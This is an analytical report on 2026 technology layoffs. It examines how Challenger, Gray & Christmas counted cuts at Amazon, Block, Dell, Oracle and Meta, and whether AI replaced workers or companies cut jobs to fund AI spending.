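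If so, the April total includes people who turned the offer down and still work at Microsoft. Most of the 9,295 would be actual departures only if more than 53% of eligible employees accepted. The inference is based only on the size of the figure, and Challenger may instead have added up smaller offers from several other employers.

Microsoft announced more layoffs in July 2026, after the retirement offer, including 605 jobs in Washington (Clarridge, 2026, *The relentless drip of Seattle's tech layoffs*). It was also spending heavily on AI. Its capital expenditure had reached $72.4 billion in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year (Halverson, *Why Seattle tech companies are still laying off workers*).

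Microsoft also appeared to pull back on hiring. Its job openings in Washington fell by 46% in about a month in spring 2026, while Amazon still had more openings than any other company in the state. Both findings come from local workforce data cited in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). Microsoft's drop covers only a short period, and a company can take down job postings for many reasons. But Amazon had also announced by far the largest cuts in the region, which suggests that a count of announced cuts is a poor guide to hiring.

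### Why Challenger lists 22,028 cuts for Washington

Washington accounts for 10% of the job cuts Challenger counted in the first quarter of 2026, although only a little over 2% of Americans live there. One way to check this share is to use WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to file before a mass layoff, giving the location and number of jobs.

Amazon cut nearly 2,200 jobs in Washington in its January round, according to Clarridge, who reviewed state filings and public reports. That is about 14% of the 16,000 corporate jobs cut worldwide in that round, a total reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026).

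Challenger almost certainly counted more than Amazon's local job cuts under Washington. Otherwise, other employers would have had to announce about 19,800 cuts in the state within three months. The Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County, a local employment agency, found that layoff notices in King and other counties affected only 9,027 workers from January to August 18, including those at Amazon.

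If Challenger instead attributed all 16,000 cuts to Amazon's Seattle headquarters, 6,028 remain for other employers, which is much more plausible. This approach would also match Challenger's apparent treatment of UPS in Georgia. Even 6,028 looks high compared with the local notices, so the total may include jobs that other Washington-based employers cut elsewhere.

Recording layoffs by headquarters location is the best explanation for most of the gap, though the evidence is indirect. The council's count does not cover the whole state, and WARN notices miss small layoffs, but small layoffs could not account for a gap this large. At 100 jobs each, they would have to number nearly 200 rounds in one quarter, whereas Clarridge found at least 20 publicly announced rounds affecting Seattle-area workers in almost nine months.

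The January technology figure probably includes some Amazon jobs outside the United States, because Amazon did not break down its companywide total by country.

Recording cuts by company headquarters can also hide local losses. Meta cut 1,395 jobs in Washington in 2026 and Oracle cut 850, but both companies are based in other states. If Challenger recorded those cuts at headquarters too, its Washington figure leaves out many jobs lost in the state and includes thousands of Amazon jobs located elsewhere.

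### Layoffs and employment around Seattle

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, provides a better measure of the local effect. It found that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any other state except California. Challenger's figure for a single quarter is about twice as high, although it covers all industries.

Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, told Nickelsburg that national layoffs were averaging about 6,000 a month, compared with 2,000 a month between 2015 and 2019. If both numbers refer to technology workers, as the context suggests, Washington had about 15% of the national total.

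Layoffs in Washington state picked up in 2026. By mid-May, employers had reported more than 4,000 layoffs in the information sector, a government category that includes software and internet companies, a faster pace than in 2024 or 2025. By August 18 the number had reached 6,766, three-quarters of all workers affected by layoff notices in King and other counties.

Many of the later rounds were small. Clarridge lists nine rounds between early August and mid-September, from 52 jobs at Google to 359 at Oracle. Together they cut 1,044 jobs in Washington, less than half the number Amazon cut there in January.

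King County, which includes Seattle, Bellevue and Redmond, had 800 fewer information-sector jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, while its total employment grew by 6,700.

Several thousand layoffs are consistent with a net loss of 800 jobs because companies were also hiring. Washington's chief labor economist, Anneliese Vance-Sherman, told Clarridge that new hiring was more or less keeping pace with departures. Employment in the state's information sector fell in 2022 and 2023 and has stayed roughly flat since. She called this unusual for an industry that used to grow quickly.

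She also cautioned that layoff notices record planned cuts. Some of these had not yet happened, and some workers find another job before their last day. The notices therefore overstate how many people had become unemployed by the summer.

Unemployment has nonetheless been high for the region. King County's rate was 4.9% in July, compared with 4.5% for the state. Earlier in the year, the public radio station KUOW reported a rate above 5% for the Seattle area and attributed it to technology layoffs.

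Layoffs are probably only part of the explanation. A loss of 800 information jobs is small for a county that gained 6,700 jobs overall. Slow hiring can raise unemployment even when few jobs disappear, because people who lose their jobs search for longer and graduates have trouble finding a first job. Simon considered the lack of hiring a bigger change in the technology workforce than layoffs, with the hiring rate falling month after month. She also pointed out that many times more people were still employed in technology than had been laid off.

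Simon found it difficult to tell from the data whether AI was behind the layoffs. She thought companies were cutting jobs or leaving them unfilled because they expected AI tools to make employees much more productive, though those gains had not yet fully arrived. That would be a third possibility besides replacement and AI washing, since the employer sincerely expects these gains but AI does not yet do the work.

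### Where laid-off workers went

Some of Seattle's laid-off technology workers have left the industry. Andy Challenger told Nickelsburg that they were increasingly turning to finance and health care, where employers could also use their skills. He did not say how many had switched, and the evidence on where they went comes mainly from recruiters and individual cases.

Daniel DePaolo is a software engineer with 20 years of experience. Sports Illustrated laid him off, and so did a startup six months after he joined it. He quit his next job because of burnout, expecting to find another, as he always had. After about seven months of searching, he took a job driving a private shuttle for Microsoft employees. Because he quit his last technology job, his case is better evidence of how hard it had become to get hired than of layoffs.

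Others have moved into contract work. Russell Ollie worked for Microsoft as a data analyst for about 10 months before the company laid him off in 2025. He then took a contract position at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. He would have preferred a permanent job, and CoreWeave has promised him one.

Megan Slabinski, a regional president at the staffing firm Robert Half, said more people who used to work full-time were considering contract work. She attributed this partly to AI, because companies that need a particular skill today may not need it in a year or two. Her firm earns money from temporary placements, so it has an interest in the trend. But Caroline Walsh of the research firm Gartner told Halverson about a similar pattern, in which companies cut employees who then return as contractors because somebody still has to do the work. In those cases, AI has not replaced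 the worker, even if the employer mentioned AI when announcing the cut.

Workers who kept their jobs have become reluctant to leave them. Derek Tellin, a systems administrator in Seattle, was the only member of his four-person team to stay after a private equity firm bought his company. He turned down severance because he had no other job lined up. After he lost a job in 2018, he interviewed regularly and found a new one within about four months. By March 2026 he had sent out 180 applications and had gotten one interview in three months.

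## February and March 2026: Block, Dell, Meta and Oracle

Amazon's January layoffs account for 16,000 of the 52,050 technology job cuts that Challenger counted in the first quarter of 2026. The payments company Block and the computer maker Dell account for about 15,000 more. Meta and the software company Oracle were also laying people off by the end of March, but Oracle had not released a total for Challenger to count.

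### Companies behind the 52,050 cuts

Challenger does not publish a breakdown by company. The table below uses the companies' own figures and assumes that Challenger entered them unchanged.

| Company | Month counted | Job cuts | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | January | 16,000 | 31% |
| Dell | March | about 11,000 | 21% |
| Block | February | about 4,000 | 8% |
| All other technology companies | January to March | about 21,050 | 40% |

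Amazon and Dell together make up about 27,000 cuts, or 52% of the quarter's total.

Challenger must have counted Block under technology rather than FinTech, a separate category whose total for February was only 110. CFO Dive (2026) also names Amazon and Block among the technology firms behind the increase in January and February.

These three employers account for most of the month-to-month change in technology job cuts. Without them, the totals for January, February and March are about 6,300, 7,000 and 7,700, a slight increase each month with no sudden jump in March.

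### Block's cut of 4,000 jobs

Block owns Square, a payment system for businesses, and the payment app Cash App. On February 26, 2026, its founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just over 6,000. Banking Dive describes the plan as relying on AI to replace the eliminated workers. Block also had staff abroad, and Kurtenbach (2026) reported that it was unclear where the jobs would be cut.

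Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools", his term for AI, "have changed what it means to build and run a company." He said Block was already seeing this internally. He said a much smaller team could do more and better work with the tools the company was building, and that those tools were improving faster every week. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) quotes a post in which he also credited "smaller and flatter teams", similar to Amazon's wish for fewer layers of management.

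His explanation combines a claim about work AI was already doing at Block, a forecast, and a view about how to organize a company. Only the first is a claim that AI had replaced workers.

Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to Angelo (2026) in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*. That year ends in February 2027. So far, even other companies with large reductions have stayed well below Block's 40%. Dell's workforce fell by 10% in its latest fiscal year and Oracle's by 13%.

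Block had better grounds than many employers for citing AI. It had invested heavily in AI tools and built its own, Goose, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). But Bloomberg also reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds, often after annual performance reviews.

One of those rounds was still going on in February. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported on February 7 that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs. Nineteen days later, the planned reduction was about 40%. AI tools are unlikely to have improved enough in that time to explain the difference. Management may already have been preparing the larger cut, or it may have decided to cut ahead of improvements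 it expected.

Block also had a financial reason to emphasize AI. Its shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the morning after the announcement, Kurtenbach reports. Investors would probably have been less enthusiastic if Dorsey had said the company was too large for its business. His explanation may still be true, but the rise in the share price isn't evidence that AI could do the work.

The cuts included people who worked on AI. Fortune's *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (2026) describes one of them. AI is unlikely to have taken over a job that Block had filled only weeks before. Her dismissal fits better with a decision to run the whole company with fewer people.

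Employers cited AI for 4,680 job cuts in February. Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not name Block in its report for that month, but it very likely counted Block's 4,000 cuts under AI, because Dorsey had plainly blamed AI for them. If so, Block accounted for 85% of the AI total, and all other employers together cited AI for only about 680 of their cuts that month, or 1.5%.

### How Dell's annual filing became a March job cut

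Dell filed its annual report with US regulators on March 16, 2026, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*. The company reported about 97,000 employees on January 30, down from about 108,000 a year earlier. Dell did not announce a layoff of 11,000 people in March; that figure is the difference between the two headcounts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026) cites the filing as the main source of March's technology total.

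Dell Technologies attributes the decline to "disciplined cost management in coordination with our ongoing business modernization initiatives". It lists "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions" as measures to align its investments with its priorities. Dell does not mention AI in this passage.

Limiting external hiring reduces headcount through attrition, without layoffs. FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* notes that Dell did not say how many people it laid off and how many positions it left open. Dell did lay off some people, and People Matters puts its severance costs for the year at $569 million, down from $693 million the year before. That is about $52,000 for each of the 11,000 jobs, but the average per person who received severance would be higher if many employees left on their own.

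Dell's sale of Secureworks, a cybersecurity company, to Sophos may account for another part of the decline. Dell completed the sale on February 3, 2025, three days after the date of the earlier headcount. If the 108,000 included Secureworks employees, the sale removed them from Dell's headcount even if they kept their jobs under Sophos.

The figure also covers Dell's employees worldwide. Dell owns factories in seven countries and makes about 45% of its revenue outside the United States. Challenger, Gray & Christmas nevertheless seems to have assigned the whole decline to Texas, where Dell has its headquarters. The state's total rose from 606 cuts in February to 15,793 in March. The firm uses a company's headquarters unless the announcement specifies another location, and a company-wide headcount doesn't give a location.

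The Dell figure is further off in timing than in geography. Dell's fiscal year ran from early February 2025 to January 30, 2026, so eleven of its twelve months fell in 2025. If employees left at an even pace, about 10,000 of the 11,000 had left before the first quarter of 2026 began, and none left in March. If Challenger had already counted smaller Dell layoffs during 2025, for example from state notices, it also counted those jobs twice.

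Dell had been shrinking for several years. CRN calculates a 27% decline since fiscal 2023, which implies that Dell had about 133,000 employees then. The latest decrease was slightly smaller than the previous one, when headcount fell from about 120,000 to 108,000, according to Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*. A reader of the March 2026 Challenger report could easily mistake this slow, continuing reduction for a sudden one.

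Weak business does not explain the reduction either. Dell reported strong demand for AI servers, and its operating income rose 31% to $8.1 billion. Its operating expenses fell 3%, while research and development spending stayed at $3.1 billion, so the salary savings did not visibly increase research. Some of the savings may have gone to the additional components Dell bought to meet demand for AI servers, but Dell could also have paid for them from higher sales.

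The company expects to continue the same cost measures in fiscal 2027, so its next annual report, due around March 2027, will probably show another decline. Whether Challenger counts that decline could change the first-quarter comparison again.

### Whether Challenger counted Dell under AI

Challenger did not publish the reason it assigned to Dell's 11,000 cuts. In its March tables, only AI, with 15,341 cuts, and closings, with 13,931, were large enough to include them. Restructuring had 8,726 cuts and cost-cutting had 6,514.

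This conclusion holds even if Challenger counted somewhat fewer Dell jobs. Challenger wrote that Dell primarily made up the technology total of 18,720, which suggests that Dell accounted for more than half, or at least 9,361. That is still more than all the cuts attributed to restructuring. The conclusion would be wrong only if Challenger divided Dell's reduction among several reasons.

Comparing the two candidates with earlier months points to AI:

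| Cited reason | January 2026 | February 2026 | March 2026 | March without 11,000 cuts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 7,624 | 4,680 | 15,341 | 4,341 |
| Closing | 12,738 | 10,736 | 13,931 | 2,931 |

Challenger more likely counted Dell's cuts under AI than under closings, although Dell's own words would fit cost-cutting best. If Dell's cuts were under closings, cuts attributed to closings at other employers fell by nearly three-quarters from February to March. If they were under AI, AI cuts at other employers came to 4,341 in March, only about 7% below February's AI total. Dell's filing also describes no closing that would explain 11,000 job cuts.

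Challenger may have listed Dell under AI because that category has long included companies that cut jobs while turning toward AI development, and Dell's server business was growing because of AI. Andy Challenger said in the March report that companies were moving budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs. Dell might fit that description, but it did not give this as the reason for its smaller workforce.

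The classification of Dell's cuts would have determined the report's headline. If they had been counted under cost-cutting, that would have been the leading reason in March, with about 17,500 cuts. AI would have accounted for about 4,300, or 7% of the total instead of 25%, and would have ranked fifth, behind cost-cutting, closings, restructuring and market conditions.

Challenger's tables don't show how many of the technology cuts were attributed to AI. If Dell's cuts were counted under AI, the share in March was between 59% and 82%. For the whole quarter, counting both Dell's and Block's cuts under AI would put the share between 29% and 53%.

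Block would then have accounted for 85% of the AI figure in February, and Dell for 72% in March. Dow, the chemical maker, probably accounted for much of January's total. The monthly changes in job cuts attributed to AI in early 2026 mostly reflect which large employer reported cuts and how Challenger classified them.

### Meta's Reality Labs and Oracle's March layoffs

In March, Meta was cutting jobs at Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Challenger linked these layoffs to Meta's turn toward AI in its March report, but gave no number. According to Halverson, the 52,050 figure did not include recent layoffs at Meta or those Oracle disclosed in late March. Together, the layoffs at the two companies affected hundreds of employees in the Seattle area.

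Meta made the Reality Labs cuts because it wanted to put more effort into AI and less into headsets. That shift does not require an AI system to do the work of the people who left, but Challenger's definition would still allow the firm to count such cuts under AI.

FOX 13 News' *More tech layoffs* says Reuters reported in March that Meta was planning larger layoffs, which could affect a fifth of its workforce. A news report about a plan is weaker evidence than a company announcement, and Meta did not make its next large round of layoffs until May.

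Oracle's reduction was larger than Dell's. Oracle emailed termination notices to staff in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico early in the morning, according to The Next Web's *Oracle's workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout*. Press reports in March put the number of people affected at 10,000 to 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026), but Oracle gave no total.

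Challenger's state figures confirm that it did not count a layoff of that size at Oracle, which has its headquarters in Austin, Texas. Besides Dell's 11,000 cuts, Challenger counted only about 4,800 in Texas in March, less than half the lowest estimate for Oracle.

A better figure came in June, when Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), listed about 141,000 full-time employees on May 31, 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026) gives about 162,000 a year earlier, so the workforce had shrunk by 21,000, or 13%.

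Like Dell's 11,000, this figure is a net change in headcount, though many news reports describe it as 21,000 layoffs. It covers a year that began in June 2025, well before the March emails. Resignations add to it and new hires reduce it, so Oracle may have laid off more or fewer than 21,000 people. The highest March estimate, 30,000, looks doubtful because Oracle would have had to hire at least 9,000 people in the same year to end up with a net decline of 21,000.

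Layoffs were almost certainly a large part of the decline at Oracle, because its severance and other exit costs rose to $1.84 billion from $374 million the year before, Cyprus Mail reports. That is about $88,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs, compared with $52,000 at Dell. The difference might mean that fewer of Oracle's departures were voluntary, but the two companies also employ different kinds of workers in different countries, and Oracle's figure includes exit costs other than severance.

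Most of the planned reduction had probably taken place by the end of May. Oracle expected its 2026 restructuring plan to cost up to $2.1 billion and had already recorded $1.8 billion, according to RTTNews' *Oracle cuts about 21,000 jobs in FY26 amid increasing AI adoption*. The company also told investors that it would continue to adjust its workforce.

Unlike Dell, Oracle said that using AI across its operations had reduced its workforce, according to Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*. Engadget adds that Oracle expected AI might lead to further reductions. Oracle also listed other reasons, including changes in management, products and strategy, performance problems and acquisitions. It did not say how much of the 21,000 reduction came from each, so AI could account for anywhere from a small part of it to most of it.

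One former Oracle employee believes that AI was replacing her. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) calls her Lindsay because she is in a legal dispute with Oracle and did not want to use her real name. She said the company had pressured staff to use AI, and that by using it they were training something that would eventually replace them. The newspaper also attributes the loss of her job to Oracle's increased investment in AI, which is a budget shift, and the two explanations could both be true. She had no evident way of knowing whether the AI tools could do her work after she left. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper.

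Challenger therefore counted Dell's headcount reduction in the first quarter, probably under AI, although Dell had not attributed it to AI. It left out Oracle's reduction, which Oracle later did attribute to AI. The two were treated differently because Dell, whose fiscal year ends in January, published its headcount earlier than Oracle, whose fiscal year ends in May.

### The record without Dell and with Oracle

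Without Dell's 11,000 cuts, the technology total for the first quarter of 2026 would be 41,050. That is 11% more than the 37,097 cuts in the same quarter of 2025 but 1,392 fewer than the 42,442 in 2024, so 2026 would no longer have the highest first-quarter total since 2023.

Dell's two headcounts, each rounded to the nearest thousand, imply a decline of at least 10,000. Technology would have stayed ahead of 2024 only if Challenger had counted fewer than 9,608 jobs at Dell, so the record does not stand even after allowing for rounding.

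Removing Dell from only the 2026 figures is not quite fair, though, because its workforce also shrank in the earlier years. Dell's March 2024 filing showed about 6,000 cuts, according to CBS News' *U.S. companies announced over 90,000 job cuts in March*. Challenger may or may not have included them in its total for that quarter.

The evidence is clearer for 2025. Reuters reported Dell's decline of 12,000 on March 25, 2025, but Challenger's total for Texas rose by only 4,244 that month. Under its usual rule, Challenger cannot have counted the 12,000 in the first quarter. It apparently used Dell's filing in 2026 but ignored a larger decline in the previous year's filing.

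The next table treats Dell the same way in all three years. It is uncertain how Challenger treated Dell in 2024, so the table gives both possibilities.

| First-quarter technology cuts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 42,442 | 37,097 | 52,050 |
| Dell left out, if Challenger counted it in 2024 | 36,442 | 37,097 | 41,050 |
| Dell left out, if Challenger did not count it in 2024 | 42,442 | 37,097 | 41,050 |
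| Dell included, if Challenger counted it in 2024 | 42,442 | 49,097 | 52,050 |
| Dell included, if Challenger did not count it in 2024 | 48,442 | 49,097 | 52,050 |

The 2026 quarter still ranks first in every version except one. But the published 40% increase over 2025 shrinks to 11% if Dell is excluded from both years and to 6% if it is included in both, so most of the increase comes from counting Dell's annual decline in only one of the two years.

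Including Oracle's layoffs, by contrast, raises the total. The following table adds several possible figures for them to the quarter. The lowest assumes that 35% of the 21,000 jobs were in the United States, which is the US share of Oracle's remaining employees. Engadget notes that the actual US number is unknown.

| Oracle jobs added | Total with Dell | Total without Dell |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 52,050 | 41,050 |
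| 7,300 (estimated US share) | 59,350 | 48,350 |
| 10,000 (lowest March report) | 62,050 | 51,050 |
| 21,000 (net decline over the fiscal year) | 73,050 | 62,050 |
| 30,000 (highest March report) | 82,050 | 71,050 |

Adding any of the figures for Oracle would bring the 2026 total back above the published total for 2024, even without Dell. Oracle would need to have cut only 1,393 jobs before the end of March. Press reports put the March layoffs at 10,000 or more, so technology companies probably cut more jobs in early 2026 than Challenger counted in early 2024. None of the totals reaches the 102,391 of early 2023.

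The larger Oracle figures overstate the effect on the first quarter, because some of the 21,000 employees left before January and others after March. Adding Oracle also corrects the 2026 count but not the counts for earlier years. Companies may have made large layoffs in early 2024 without publishing a total, and Challenger would have missed those too.

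## Rising AI costs and the reasons companies gave

Oracle told investors that AI had reduced its workforce, and it was also spending billions of dollars on AI data centers. Either could explain why the company shrank by 21,000 employees. Few of those jobs are likely to return if AI took over the work, but if Oracle cut them to pay for data centers, the work still has to be done and the company may need to hire again.

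### What would support each explanation

Replacement by AI is the hardest explanation to prove because it requires evidence about the work itself. The employer would need to name the tasks that an AI system had taken over before the layoffs. Output and quality should then hold up without new hires or contractors in the same roles. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, recommends a similar check to companies that adopt AI. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), she advises them to pick a specific problem, decide how to measure success and compare the results with the old way of working.

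A company that is shifting its budget from payroll to AI should show rising capital expenditure, falling payroll, tight cash, and statements to investors that the savings help pay for AI. It may cut jobs that AI cannot do while hiring for AI projects.

An accusation of AI washing is credible only if another cause explains the cuts at least as well, such as a cost-cutting program that began before the company mentioned AI. A vague plan is also a warning sign. Human Resources Director points out that a plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting if the company cannot name the work it will redesign or the skills it will build.

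Some companies also have a motive to exaggerate. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares have sometimes jumped after a company turned to AI. Its example is the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI. Allbirds was changing its business rather than explaining a layoff, so its gain is only indirect evidence of what investors reward.

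David Stout, who runs the AI startup webAI, told HR Dive (2026) that the story of AI replacing workers suits companies with huge infrastructure costs. He thinks helping people work better is too small a market to justify that spending, but replacing them is a large enough one. Stout favors specialized AI over giant models, so he is criticizing a rival approach. Even if a company has this motive, it could still be telling the truth.

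### Andy Challenger's remarks in March and April 2026

Andy Challenger has said both that AI is replacing workers and that companies are cutting jobs to fund it. In the March report, published on April 2, he said, "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs." He added that AI was actually replacing jobs at technology companies, "where AI can replace coding functions", as Blumenfeld quotes him. Other industries were still testing the technology, which he thought could not completely replace jobs there but was causing job losses anyway.

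In an interview published on April 15 in IT Brew's *AI* (2026), he said that more and more technology companies "directly attribute their job cut announcements to artificial intelligence". He included companies that replaced jobs directly and companies that cut staff in lower-priority functions to move toward AI, so a job cut attributed to AI in this sense doesn't necessarily mean that AI now does the work.

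He emphasized money more in the report for April, published in early May. He said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced (Blumenfeld). The remark does not establish how many jobs AI was replacing.

The Challenger report does not separate jobs replaced by AI from jobs cut to shift budgets toward it, so its tables don't show how many of March's 15,341 AI cuts involved work that AI had taken over.

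### The cost argument and the latest spending figures

In April 2026, Gartner's Caroline Walsh told Halverson that the technology layoffs "may be more related to AI costs". She was not seeing large companies lay people off just because of productivity gains. She said companies betting on AI were looking for "transfusions of cash", and that cutting staff was a quick but not always lasting way to get it.

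Jean Atelsek, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, said Wall Street investors were losing patience because too little income was reaching the companies that did the spending. By then Oracle's shares had fallen 25% since the start of the year, Microsoft's 21%, Meta's 11% and Amazon's 7%.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on an April 29 earnings call that a leaner company would move faster while "helping to offset the substantial investments we're making". HR Dive also reports that Meta had just over 77,900 employees at the end of March, 1% fewer than three months earlier, because cuts in some functions had outweighed hiring in infrastructure and in the teams that bring in revenue. Her statement and the hiring pattern both fit a budget shift, although Li also gave speed as a reason.

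Spending has risen further since then:

- Meta began the year with a forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. Meta (2026) gave a range of $130 billion to $145 billion in July. In October it raised the lower end to $135 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).
- Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. It planned $200 billion for 2026 in February and $220 billion by July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, reports. It expects a significant increase in 2027, according to a Chinese account of its earnings call, 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).
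- Microsoft spent more than $88 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. It expects about $170 billion for calendar 2026 and more than $50 billion in the last quarter alone, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.
- Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, compared with $8.5 billion a year earlier, as 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) reports. Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*, puts its forecast for the fiscal year at $90 billion to $95 billion.

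The next table gives the latest quarterly results. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after operating costs and capital expenditure.

| Company | Quarter ended | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Forecast for the year | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Amazon | September 30, 2026 | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion (2026) | –$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Microsoft | September 30, 2026 | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion (2026) | positive |
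| Meta | September 30, 2026 | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion (2026) | –$2.1 billion in the quarter |
| Oracle | August 31, 2026 | $28.5 billion | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) | –$5.4 billion in the quarter |

Atelsek's point about income has become weaker as the companies' sales have grown. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

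Cash remains a problem, however. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over twelve months, but the company spent $42.4 billion more than that. Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in a year. Its capital expenditure nearly doubled over the same period, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and rose by more than free cash flow fell.

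Oracle is in the tightest financial position. It forecasts revenue of at least $90 billion for the fiscal year, about the same as its planned capital expenditure. It has $125 billion of debt, and it has less cash and a lower credit rating than the largest cloud companies. Its customers bear some of the pressure, because Oracle expects its own net cash spending to be at most $70 billion, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*. Still, a need for cash explains layoffs better at Oracle than at Microsoft, which earned $36.6 billion in its latest quarter and expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its fiscal year.

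### What layoffs save compared with AI spending

Meta's layoffs in May 2026 show how little job cuts contribute to these budgets. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs. If each cost the company $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, an assumed figure, the saving is:

8,000 × $300,000 = $2.4 billion a year

The layoffs would save about 2% of Meta's capital expenditure for one year, based on the $125 billion midpoint of its original forecast, or 1.7% based on the $140 billion midpoint of its October forecast. The $15 billion increase in the midpoint during the year is more than six times that saving.

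That comparison understates the effect on profit. A company deducts most salaries from its profit immediately, but it spreads the cost of a data center over the years it expects to use the equipment. If Meta spread $125 billion evenly over five years, also an assumption, the yearly expense would be $25 billion, and the saving of $2.4 billion would offset about 10% of it.

The five-year period is plausible but uncertain. Chips wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings, and they make up a growing share of the spending. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital expenditure goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Spreading the cost over four years would lower the offset to just under 8%. But Oracle said it had renewed or resold all its expiring contracts for AI chips at prices 20% higher, and most of those chips were at least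 four years old. That suggests some equipment stays valuable for five years or longer.

The 10% also applies only to the first year's purchases. If Meta spent $125 billion every year, the yearly expense would grow to $125 billion by the fifth year, and the same layoffs would again offset only 2%. To keep the offset near 10%, Meta would have to cut another 8,000 jobs each year, or 40,000 in five years, which is more than half of its March 2026 workforce.

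Even dismissing all 77,900 employees would not offset the $25 billion yearly expense from a single year's investment. At $300,000 each, they cost about $23.4 billion a year.

The assumed saving was also small compared with Meta's other expenses. In July it expected total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for 2026. Meta (2025) had forecast $116 billion to $118 billion for 2025, about $50 billion less. In a full year, the layoffs would offset about 5% of that increase. Legal charges in the second quarter were $2.4 billion, as much as the assumed saving, and a settlement over teenagers' mental health cost another $9.9 billion in the third quarter.

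The same assumption of $300,000 per job gives rough figures for the other companies. The table uses Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs, Microsoft's 2025 layoffs, Oracle's net decline in headcount, and the midpoint of each company's latest spending forecast.

| Company | Jobs | Assumed yearly saving | Yearly capital expenditure | Saving as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 8,000 | $2.4 billion | $140 billion | 1.7% |
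| Microsoft | 15,000 | $4.5 billion | $170 billion | 2.6% |
| Amazon | 30,000 | $9.0 billion | $220 billion | 4.1% |
| Oracle | 21,000 | $6.3 billion | $92.5 billion | 6.8% |

Oracle's share is probably too high, because most of its employees work outside the United States, often for lower pay. None of the savings figures account for severance, which reduces the benefit in the first year.

Layoffs therefore cannot finance the AI buildout, which these companies pay for with revenue from their existing businesses, reserves and debt. A budget shift is still a believable motive, because job cuts can protect profit a little while the cost of new equipment builds up, and they let executives show impatient investors that they are controlling some costs. But the size of a company's AI spending is a poor guide to how many jobs it will cut, since no realistic number of layoffs would cover that spending.

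### What companies report about AI and smaller teams

A company could also cut jobs because AI lets fewer people do the work, regardless of how much the company spends on data centers. The case for replacement is strongest in programming, the only area where Andy Challenger said in the March report that AI was already replacing roles. Amazon, for example, said six engineers did a job that would once have taken 40 people a year, and Block also said that AI tools let a much smaller team do more.

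In April, Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, announced that it would cut 16% of its workforce and close more than 300 open positions. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, wrote that AI would help teams reduce repetitive work and move faster. He also wanted to focus on the most valuable investments, cut yearly costs by more than $500 million and bring the company closer to a profit. Snap might well have needed to save that money without AI, so his explanation only partly supports the idea that AI replaced workers.

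Hood said in April that Microsoft's headcount had fallen over the year to the end of March and would fall again in the next fiscal year, because the company wanted teams "that operate with pace and agility". Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* lists revenue growth of 19% for the quarter to September. Higher revenue with fewer employees would be consistent with AI replacing workers, but much of the growth came from renting out computing capacity, which takes a lot of equipment and relatively few extra people.

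Oracle offers more specific evidence about tasks. Mike Sicilia, one of its chief executives, said in September that complex healthcare systems, which used to take many dozens of months to get running, now took fewer than ten. For some customers of its NetSuite business software, he said, the wait had fallen from ten months or more to less than ten weeks. Saving that much time would let Oracle serve more customers with the same staff, or employ fewer staff. But Sicilia was promoting a new AI tool for this work, and he did not say how many jobs it had made unnecessary.

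AI can also take over a task without eliminating the job. Andy Challenger described a large company whose AI system answers employees' questions about benefits and the staff handbook. The company did not cut its human resources staff, who now have more time for long conversations about careers.

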